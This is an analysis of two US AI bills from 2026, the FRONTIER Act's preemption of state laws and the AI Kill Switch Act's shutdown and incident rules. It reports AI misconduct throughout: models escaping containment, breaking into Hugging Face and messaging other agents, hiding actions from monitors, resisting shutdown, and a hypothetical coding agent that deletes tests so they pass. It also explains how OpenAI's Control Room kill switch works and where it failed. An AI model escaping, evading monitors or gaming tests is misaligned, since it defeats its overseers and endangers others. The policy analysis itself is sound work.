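### Whether the existing laws would survive as "old" ones

The bill doesn't define "new". King describes the federal framework as taking precedence over new state laws, so a state could argue that the clause doesn't block its existing duties. But the sponsors meant the clause to cover existing laws too. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it is aimed at. The clause also bans states from enforcing rules as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing laws, since a state that can't adopt a new rule has nothing new to enforce.

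Courts would probably side with the sponsors, because courts look for what Congress intended. In 2016, the Supreme Court stopped presuming in the states' favor when a federal law has an express preemption clause, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the sponsors could avoid a lawsuit by deleting one word or naming the three laws in the bill.

### Narrower than the June draft, but permanent

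The June draft's three-year bar would have applied to every state law aimed specifically at AI development. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) listed two more California laws that the draft would have displaced wholly or partly. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video. Neither law is about catastrophic risk, so section 9 would leave both in force.

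The change also resolves some unclear cases. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the draft might block a chatbot law that required changes to how a developer trains or tests a model before release. Training isn't one of section 9's three areas, so the bill would no longer block most such laws.

King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption clause. Bullock thought the clause made the whole draft harmful as written, but he would have accepted a "one-to-one" exchange of state rules on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports for strong federal ones. Section 9 comes close to that, and he praised the July bill. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft but backed the bill. In *ICYMI*, a press release on the endorsement, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office credited the narrower clause, which it described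 as leaving child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement to the states.

The sponsors justify blocking state laws by arguing that AI risks cross state lines, as Obernolte and Trahan did in June in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. King adds that contradictory state rules could force companies to build separate products for different states. That hasn't happened with the three frontier laws, which share most of their definitions. A company can satisfy all three by meeting the shortest deadlines and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires, so King's argument depends on what the other 47 states might do.

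The bar on state laws would be narrower, but it would no longer expire after three years. In June, Trahan's office had defended the three-year limit as a way of forcing Congress to stay engaged. The federal duties would also become permanent, but ARI objects that a permanent clause would restrict the states until Congress passed another law to change it.

### How long companies would have no rules to follow

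ARI's other main complaint is about timing. State laws would fall immediately, while the federal market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill's own deadlines support the complaint, but for different duties from the one ARI chose. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, these gaps would follow:

| Duty | Federal duty starts | Time without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on new models | First release after enactment | None |
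| 24-hour reports of imminent danger | On enactment | None |
| Other incident reports | By 30 June 2027 | Up to six months |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | By 30 June 2027 | Up to six months |
| Published safety framework | 1 January 2028 | One year in California and New York |
| Yearly compliance audit | 1 January 2028 | Little or none, since Illinois's audits also start in 2028 |

The wait for licensed assessors would not create such a gap, because no state law requires the kind of assessment they would do. The main loss would be the safety frameworks, which California has required developers to publish and follow since January 2026. For a year, nobody would be able to make a company follow one. Reports on new models could also lack risk assessments, since a company without a framework might have none to include.

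The gap would grow if Congress acted later. If the same text became law in January 2029, Illinois's audits would have been running for a year, and companies could then wait up to a year before hiring a federal auditor.

For some companies the gap would be permanent. A developer with $2 billion of annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over 36 months would need a framework under California's law, which sets only a revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require neither a framework nor an audit from that developer, because its spending would be below the bill's $1 billion threshold.

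Rep. Lori Trahan's office published a favorable statement from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. That would remove the delay but not the difference in thresholds. It would add little burden for companies, since they already have to comply in California.

### If the federal duties failed

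The bill does not make section 9's bar on state laws depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, it would probably leave the bar in force, because judges usually remove only the invalid part of a law. States would then be unable to impose similar duties themselves.

The most likely legal challenge to the federal frameworks is that forcing a company to publish its views on risk violates its freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on that argument to keep part of a California law on hold that would have made online services report on how their products might harm children. The First Amendment binds states as well as Congress, so a ruling against the federal frameworks on this ground would also endanger California's. Section 9 would then block little state law that could have survived without it. States would lose more if the federal duties failed for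 a reason that didn't apply to state law, such as a flaw in how Congress gave power to the Commerce Department or private assessors.

Neglect could have the same effect. If Commerce opened its reporting channel two years late, developers wouldn't have to report most incidents to anyone, and states still couldn't require the reports.

### Laws that protect patients and consumers

ARI also warns that the wording could block state laws on harm to patients and consumers. That seems unlikely for laws on disclosures and audits, because the bill's wording on both is limited to catastrophic risk. A state could still require a developer to publish the error rate of its cancer-screening model, for example.

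The incident-reporting clause is broader, covering "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" with no minimum harm. Read literally, section 9 would block a state law requiring the developer of that screening model to tell the health department whenever the model missed a tumor. The state could instead require hospitals to report, since they deploy the model, but a hospital that had trained its own model would count as a developer.

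Companies that both build a model and offer it to the public are harder to classify. If a state required chatbot companies to report suicides linked to their products, the exception for minors would protect the law as it applied to children. For adults, the company would argue that it was a developer reporting a safety incident, while the state would argue that it was regulating a deployed service.

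A court might read the clause more narrowly than it is worded. The clause's heading is "Frontier AI incident reporting", its examples include stolen weights and loss of control, and the sponsors' summary describes the whole section as dealing with catastrophic risk. Limiting the clause to the critical safety incidents that the bill already defines would remove the ambiguity.

### The role left to state attorneys general

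State attorneys general could no longer enforce much of their own states' AI law, but they could help enforce the federal act. Those who opted in would receive developers' incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, along with redacted compliance audits and licensed assessors' reports. They could sue for penalties and court orders, and an assessor could refer a company's violations to them directly.

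This exchange would partly benefit California's attorney general. Federal incident reports would include thefts of model weights even if no one had yet been hurt, and the maximum penalty would rise from $1 million per violation to $1 million per day. But no state could enforce an emergency order, and federal lawsuits would take priority over state ones.

Trahan's office defended shared enforcement in its June document as a way to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The July text doesn't fully achieve that. Only state attorneys general who have opted in under Commerce's regulations can sue, but the bill doesn't require Commerce to write those regulations and sets no deadline. Commerce could therefore try to keep the states out by not writing the regulations.

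### California's new laws on outside assessors

California continued to pass AI laws while the bill was pending in Congress. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, both on outside checks of AI. He said the technology required "sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the Democrat who wrote SB 813, called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

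SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to designate independent verification organizations, which will assess new frontier models (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). These would be separate from the assessors of the same name that Commerce would license. A California State Assembly analysis called them "super-auditors" able to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. Fathom sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Unregistered firms will not be able to sell the audits the bill covers.

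Section 9 would probably not block SB 813 or AB 1405, because it bars only obligations on developers. McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, and AB 1405 regulates auditors. But section 9 would stop California from later making SB 813's assessments compulsory. Virginia passed a law in 2026 to study a similar system. Section 9 would allow the study, but Virginia could not require developers to take part. Either state could still require an assessment from companies that sell AI to its agencies.

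Under AB 1405, an assessor with a federal license might also need to register in California before working there. If the state refused the registration, a court would have to decide whether the refusal obstructed federal law.

LaCasse noted that neither California law requires developers to have a kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would require one nationally, but it would not generally bar state laws. Its only preemption provision prevents state public-records laws from applying to the information that companies submit. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would remain in force if Congress passed only that bill.

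## What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that earn large sums from advanced AI to keep the means to slow, restrict or stop their systems. They would also have to tell the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) about certain kinds of misbehavior by those systems, and DHS could order a company to act. The bill is 15 pages long and has no provisions for safety frameworks, yearly audits or licensed assessors. It would add one section to the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary of Homeland Security would use the new powers through CISA's director.

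### Which systems and companies it covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose developer used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.

Because the AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, whether a system meets it depends partly on the price of renting chips. A training run of 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, would take a leading chip of 2023 about 28 million hours at full speed. At $4 an hour, the run would cost $112 million and the system would meet the threshold. At $2 an hour, it would cost $56 million and the system would not. Real runs cost more because chips seldom reach full speed, but their cost also depends on the rental price. DHS would determine the price, and the bill doesn't specify whether it should use the price at the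 time of training or the current one. If DHS used current prices, a model could fall below the threshold just because chips had become cheaper.

A company is a covered entity if it meets three conditions:

- it operates covered technology, or a system that incorporates it;
- it offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- together with its affiliates, it had at least $500 million of gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

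A company can meet these conditions without having trained the model. If a cloud company earned $600 million by hosting a model made by Marlow, the hypothetical developer, the bill would also cover the cloud company and require it to be able to stop the copy it runs.

The revenue condition could apply to each system separately or to all of a company's covered systems together. If Marlow sold three large models that earned $200 million each, it would exceed the threshold only on the second reading. A laboratory that spent billions on training but sold nothing would have no duties under the AI Kill Switch Act, whereas the FRONTIER Act would at least require it to report incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act also exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

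CISA would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI's national security capabilities, what the systems can do, and how companies deploy them and distribute their weights. The bill doesn't limit how far CISA could change the definitions, so it could extend the law to a laboratory with no revenue or raise the thresholds until hardly any company qualified. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let its official raise thresholds but not lower them.

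The bill would let CISA redefine the companies and technology it covers, but only Congress could change the list of incidents. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) incorrectly reported that CISA would also determine which incidents count.

### Four ways to stop a system

Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical capability to:

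- stop inference, so that the model produces no output;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a violation of the law or the system's terms of service;
- shut the system down.

Stopping inference would stop a model from running, but ending users' access might not, because the company could still be running it on its own work. The third capability is the most precise. If 40 accounts were using Marlow's model to break into banks, Marlow could cut them off without affecting anyone else.

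The bill doesn't define shutting a system down or explain how that differs from stopping inference. California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a full shutdown to include halting training, which this bill doesn't mention. It's also unclear whether a covered company would need a switch for its unreleased models. A prototype could meet the definition of covered technology on computing cost alone, but the definition of a covered entity refers to technology that the company offers to others.

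The bill also does not set a time limit for stopping a system or require companies to test their switches. CISA could add both requirements in its rule. The agency would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, three months after the binding rule was due.

Without the rule, companies would have no duty to keep a switch or report incidents. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rule would be due by 1 April, which leaves very little time to draft a technical regulation and take comments on it. DHS could issue emergency orders as soon as the bill was enacted, even without the rule, so a company could receive an order before it was required to build the means to obey it.

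### Milder measures and fallback systems

In writing the rule, CISA must consider requiring companies to be able to respond in proportion to a danger. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". It would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, and companies would match their response to how severe and immediate the risk was. The possible measures are:

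- slowing the rate at which a model produces output, or limiting users' access or the computing power it gets;
- disabling or restricting one of the system's capabilities;
- suspending the system;
- shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or to an earlier version.

Suppose a new version of Marlow's model, which schedules deliveries for hospitals, starts hiding some of its actions from the company's monitors. Marlow could switch the hospitals back to the previous version while it investigated. This would work only if the old version didn't have the same fault and Marlow had kept it ready to run, with enough chips to meet the sudden demand.

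CISA must also consider the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. But CISA only has to consider these points, so a rule that required only the four basic capabilities would still comply with the bill.

### What counts as a covered incident

Covered incidents are the events that companies must report and that allow DHS to issue an order. There are four kinds, and all must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

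- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

A loss-of-control scenario is one in which the system, again outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

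- the system disobeys its developer or operator in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or other high stakes;
- it changes operating rules or safety restrictions without authorization;
- it subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it gains unauthorized access to its own weights.

Only the second kind of incident has to involve harm. This would let DHS act on early warnings, since a model that hides its actions from monitors could be dangerous long before it hurts anyone. But the definition of loss of control also covers trivial events. Suppose a programmer tells Marlow's coding agent to make some software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Read literally, the bill would require Marlow to report this, because the agent pursued a goal nobody intended. A company with millions of customers might have to report thousands of such events, and DHS would have to find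 the serious ones.

The bill is less clear about people who misuse a model. If a criminal tricks Marlow's model into writing destructive software, the model is pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, which fits the definition. But all four examples describe a system acting against its instructions or restrictions, and a court might conclude that Congress meant to cover only such cases.

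The exclusion for testing is sensible because developers deliberately tempt their models to lie or to resist being switched off, and having to report each time a model does so could discourage them from running these tests. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. It doesn't define "other structured testing" or specify whether the exclusion still applies once a model has left the test environment.

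That omission matters because the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out. The text on Representative Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters wrote the exclusion without knowing about the breach. The sponsors introduced the bill ten days later and presented it as a response to the incident.

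### From a report to an order

A company would have 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident to report it to DHS. The bill doesn't list what the report must contain. DHS could act before receiving the report, which would matter if a model were still out of control. It could subpoena documents and testimony and investigate on its own, including abroad where the law allows. The FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions don't give the Commerce Department these powers.

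Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a covered incident has occurred. Neither official consulted can veto the decision. The Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't have to warn the company, hold a hearing or give it written reasons.

The bill allows an order only after an incident has happened, although that incident could be as slight as a concealed action. Some descriptions make the power sound more preventive. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill refers to credible risk only in the section on companies' technical capabilities.

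The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It may require any of the four basic actions, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system, or other actions. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how the system ran) as soon as practicable. Investigators could use them to find out what went wrong, and the company could restart the model later. The company must also confirm to DHS that it has obeyed and, as far as practicable, tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them.

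Once the company confirmed that it had obeyed the order, DHS would have to verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic method. This is one of the bill's strengths, because the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent procedure. But if the company never confirmed, verification would not start, and DHS would have to use its general investigative powers instead.

DHS must send Congress a report naming the company, explaining the determination and listing the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require DHS to publish the order. Under the bill, federal, state, local and tribal disclosure laws don't apply to the non-public information that companies submit.

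### Challenging an order that has no end date

If DHS ordered Marlow to shut down its main model, Marlow would face these deadlines:

| Time after the order | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | Marlow preserves the records, notifies users and confirms that it has obeyed |
| 48 hours | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider |
| Seven days | Last date for the Secretary's decision, if Marlow used the full 48 hours |
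| 60 days | Last day to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order |

The Secretary has five days to decide on a petition for reconsideration, and if the Secretary doesn't respond by then, the petition is denied. Filing a petition doesn't suspend the order. Marlow may not be able to find out why its model misbehaved within 48 hours, so its petition might have to rely on guesses.

The bill doesn't require Marlow to petition the Secretary before going to court, so Marlow could apparently file on the first day. A developer contesting an order under the FRONTIER Act might wait 44 days. But the court would have less material to review, because appeals courts normally review the evidence an agency has already collected, and here there might have been no hearing or written reasons. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

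The bill also sets no end date for the order. DHS doesn't have to renew an order, review it or state what the company must do to get it lifted. If Marlow fixed its model after three months, both deadlines for a challenge would have passed, and it would depend on DHS to withdraw the order voluntarily. DHS could include an expiry date in an order. A requirement that lasted long after the danger had passed might no longer be proportionate, but the bill gives Marlow no procedure for arguing this. A final order under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would lapse after 90 days unless renewed.

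### Penalties and the 30-day correction rule

DHS could impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A year of penalties at the lower maximum would total $730 million, more than the $500 million of AI revenue that brings a company under the bill. The higher maximum is almost four times Marlow's daily revenue.

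Before setting a penalty, DHS would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It would have to consider how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame, the company's record, whether it tried in good faith to comply and whether it disclosed the violation itself. Unlike the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, DHS could set the penalty without asking the Attorney General to sue. It could also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for relief, even before a violation occurred. The bill has no criminal penalties.

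A minor violation, or one caused by a technical defect, doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This correction rule is reasonable for a late form, but it has no exception for emergencies. The bill mainly requires companies to have a working switch, so a technical defect is the most likely way to breach it. If DHS ordered Marlow to shut down a model and the switch failed because of a software bug, Marlow could repair the bug 29 days later and argue that it had never violated the law. Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the rule.

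### What developers can already do

Companies that host their own models can already stop them, as Anthropic did in June. But Anthropic could not suspend only its foreign users, and the bill might not change that. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular users, but it doesn't expressly require them to check who their users are.

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of a shutdown system. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release, including a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation.

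The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described how Control Room works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring software examines a model's reasoning and actions. If it flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers keep temporary copies of these permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. The servers also refuse requests by default if Control Room breaks down or if someone turns it off or tampers with it.

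Control Room covers research, while the bill mainly concerns products that customers use. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralized system that it can already take down, so the basic duty to have a switch would probably change little there. A law could do more by requiring companies to show that their switches work.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows why that matters. A research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

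A switch could also fail if the model disabled it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an op-ed opposing the bill, opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A company might then have to cut the power or the network connection. The bill doesn't require a switch that works independently of the model, though CISA's rule could require one.

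### The case for the bill, and the 86 percent poll

Supporters argue that AI systems increasingly act on their own, for example by making payments or changing software, and that no federal law guarantees that anyone can stop them. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, noted that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI also back the bill. ControlAI's US director, Connor Leahy, considers the bill only a first step against the danger of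 superintelligent AI.

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, compared the bill to existing powers to recall contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. An order under the bill would follow an incident, much as a recall usually follows evidence of a particular defect. But drivers can often keep using a recalled car until a garage repairs it, while a business would lose access to a hosted model once its developer turned it off.

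The sponsors' press release also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which conducts polling and research on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June and reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. It asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 percent disagreed. Support was 88 percent among Democrats, 86 percent among independents and 83 percent among Republicans.

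The poll is good evidence that the idea of an off switch is popular in both parties, but weaker evidence of support for this bill. The question didn't specify how the switch would work or mention DHS or any government power to use it. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. When voters in the same survey had to choose between stronger oversight of advanced AI and a lighter approach, support for oversight ranged from 62 to 78 percent. The survey ended the day before the June directive against Anthropic, so respondents hadn't seen what a government-ordered shutdown might look like.

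### Whether DHS would have too much power

Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, published on the conservative site Townhall, that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The CyberScoop op-ed *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argued that CISA would have far too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is.

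Lieu replies that the government already uses such power, but without suitable rules. In June it had to improvise with an export law that, he wrote, had no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He describes his bill as "graduated by design", with a shutdown as the last resort.

Lieu's bill would improve on the June directive by listing the incidents that justify an order, offering milder options and providing for court review. But DHS would only have to act in proportion, and wouldn't have to try the mildest measure first. This, the broad definition of loss of control and the lack of an end date give DHS more freedom than Lieu's description suggests. An official who wanted to pressure a company could probably find a covered incident among its millions of users. The company's main protection would be a court's view of what was proportionate.

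The bill also has no clause making DHS's power exclusive, so the government could improvise again, for example by having the Commerce Department use export law.

### Whether a switch would endanger the people who rely on AI

The CyberScoop op-ed's main objection is that a mandatory switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers could exploit. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The op-ed argues that as banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who gained access to the switch could disrupt them all.

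The comparison with the Clipper Chip is imperfect because the chip gave the government its own access, while this bill leaves the switch with the company. In most cases the bill wouldn't create a new weakness, because hosted services already have controls that can turn them off. But it might lead companies to connect those controls into one system, which would be a more valuable target. A faulty switch could also cause an outage. Control Room refuses all requests when its control system fails, which is sensible for research but would shut down a product that runs a water plant.

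As written, the bill doesn't guarantee customers a fallback system or any warning before a shutdown. Supporters can point to the graduated measures, the notice to users and CISA's duty to consider critical infrastructure. These would help if CISA turned them into firm requirements.

Foreign customers may worry more about who gives the order. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The CyberScoop op-ed argues that the bill would confirm European fears and encourage governments to buy elsewhere. The June directive had already shown that Washington could cut off foreign users, but a permanent power would be harder to dismiss as an exception.

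### Models that anyone can download

Rep. Ted Lieu said in a CNBC interview, republished by his office as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and modify. He called them "a difficult problem" and did not rule out including them in an alert system later.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed the shutdown requirement in California's earlier SB 1047, arguing that nobody would develop open-source AI if competitors could shut down their work. The Kill Switch Act addresses this objection, because a developer that only posted its weights for download wouldn't be offering a hosted service and so would probably have no duties under the act.

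However, Lieu's statement does not hold for every company that hosts such models. If an American cloud company earned $500 million by running an open-weight model that met the computing threshold, the bill would cover the company and its hosted copy. CISA could also extend the definitions to more open-weight developers, since it must consider how companies make weights available.

Because of the exemption, if a downloaded copy of an open-weight model went out of control, DHS could order any covered company hosting the same model to stop its own copies, but the bill gives it no way to order the person running the downloaded copy to shut it down. This gap is growing as Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 catch up with the leading American ones. By August officials were debating whether to restrict the Chinese models.

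## The two bills applied to the same companies and incidents

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop running a model, but on different grounds and against different companies.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce | Homeland Security (DHS), through CISA |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems with over $100 million of computing |
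| Ground for an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at risk | 15 days |
| Reach of an order | Development, release and internal use | Operation and users' access; internal use and training unclear |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
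| Court review | District court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day, and prison if willful | $20 million a day |

### Which computing threshold is lower

Converting the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million into operations requires a price for renting a chip and a realistic speed for that chip during training. The price-comparison site GetDeploying put the median price of an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, at $3.38 an hour in August 2026. Meta reported that the H100s it used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024 each managed 380 to 430 trillion operations a second, about 40 percent of the chip's maximum. At 400 trillion, the sum is:

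- $100 million ÷ $3.38 = 29.6 million chip-hours
- 29.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations = 4.3 × 10^25 operations

That is less than half of the FRONTIER Act's 10^26, so the AI Kill Switch Act would cover some smaller models. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $235 million on the same assumptions.

The largest version of Llama 3.1 falls between the two thresholds. Meta reported that training it took 30.8 million chip-hours and 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At $3.38 an hour, the computing would cost $104 million, just enough to meet the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold. Meta's totals imply about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, which suggests that 400 trillion is slightly too high as an average for a whole run.

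The price creates more uncertainty than the speed. Listings for the H100 ranged from $1.49 to more than $12 an hour, so $100 million could buy from about 10^25 to nearly 10^26 operations. Training with less precise numbers can roughly double a chip's speed, and newer chips do more work for the same money. DHS would determine the market price, and its threshold could therefore end up above or below the FRONTIER Act's.

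The bills also differ in which computing they count. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in a model's original training run and any later fine-tuning. The AI Kill Switch Act counts the computing power used to develop a system, which could include failed runs and experiments. If Marlow, the hypothetical developer, spent $60 million on a final training run and $50 million on the experiments leading up to it, DHS could argue that the system had crossed the threshold.

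### A laboratory with no sales, Meta, and a company that builds on Marlow's model

If a laboratory trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, used it only for its own research and sold nothing, Commerce could suspend the laboratory's internal use of the model under the FRONTIER Act. DHS could not act under the AI Kill Switch Act, even if the model had broken into a hospital's computers, because that bill lets DHS give orders only to covered entities, and the laboratory would not be one.

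Meta had over $160 billion in revenue in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising. The FRONTIER Act counts revenue from any source. Given its spending on AI, Meta would almost certainly enter the top tier once it had trained a frontier model. The AI Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the covered technology, and Meta could argue that it earns less than $500 million from selling access to its models. It could also argue that people use its free assistant for personal purposes, which the bill exempts.

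DHS might answer that the assistant has a commercial use because it helps Meta sell advertising. If a model that cost more than $100 million to develop also chose which advertisements people saw, DHS could try to count the advertising revenue too. The bill has no rule for dividing revenue when AI is one part of a product.

The same problem affects companies that build on other companies' models. Suppose Tern sells $900 million of accounting software a year and adds an assistant that runs on Marlow's model. Customers pay an extra $80 million for the assistant. Tern is a covered entity if all its sales count, but not if only the $80 million counts. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith reads the bill as aimed at model developers and "the initial systems builders", and thinks the revenue threshold should reassure ordinary business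 users. That is probably right for most of them, but less so for a large software company like Tern.

Even if the bill covered Tern, Tern couldn't switch off a model on Marlow's servers. It could only stop sending requests to the model and cut off its own customers.

Tern would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act if it only sent requests to Marlow. But it might become a frontier developer if it downloaded and fine-tuned someone else's frontier model. The House text counts the original training run as part of a fine-tuned model's computing power, and doesn't clearly require the same company to have done both. Under a literal reading, a small firm could become responsible for incident reports by doing $5,000 of fine-tuning. The sponsors, who say they want to spare start-ups, could prevent this by counting only the computing that a company does itself.

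### The escape of OpenAI's models

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company had not planned to release carried out most of the July break-in at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the models' activity, and the next day it connected that activity to the break-in.

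*Congress moves at tech pace* argues that leaving a test environment is a "loss of control" under the FRONTIER Act. If so, OpenAI would have had to report the escape to the Commerce Department by 23 July. The bill excludes testing only for incidents in which a model deceives its developer, so it wouldn't matter that the escape began in an evaluation.

The reporting deadline might have been much earlier. OpenAI later found that in late May, about six weeks before the models reached Hugging Face, one of its teams had noticed an agent posting messages for other agents and some unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. The bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If one team's knowledge is enough, and if unauthorized internet access is a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report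 to Commerce before the models broke into anyone else's systems.

An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The bill lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a kind of incident, but Commerce would also have needed to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage. Property includes intangibles such as data, so a wider attack on a platform used by many companies might have caused enough damage. But by the time anyone could have made this argument, OpenAI had begun stopping the evaluations, and it later isolated the research model's weights.

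The AI Kill Switch Act covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the episode would therefore fall outside the bill entirely.

OpenAI could not easily call the break-in red-teaming, because red-teaming has to happen in a controlled environment. The company would have a better defense under the undefined phrase "other structured testing," because the House text requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming.

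DHS would have two good replies. First, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, so what happened on its servers was not part of one. Second, the models had begun exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, before the evaluation that led to the break-in, and they did so during training, which is not the same as testing. A court could rule either way, but DHS's reading better fits the purpose of the exclusion, which is to let developers provoke bad behavior safely. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

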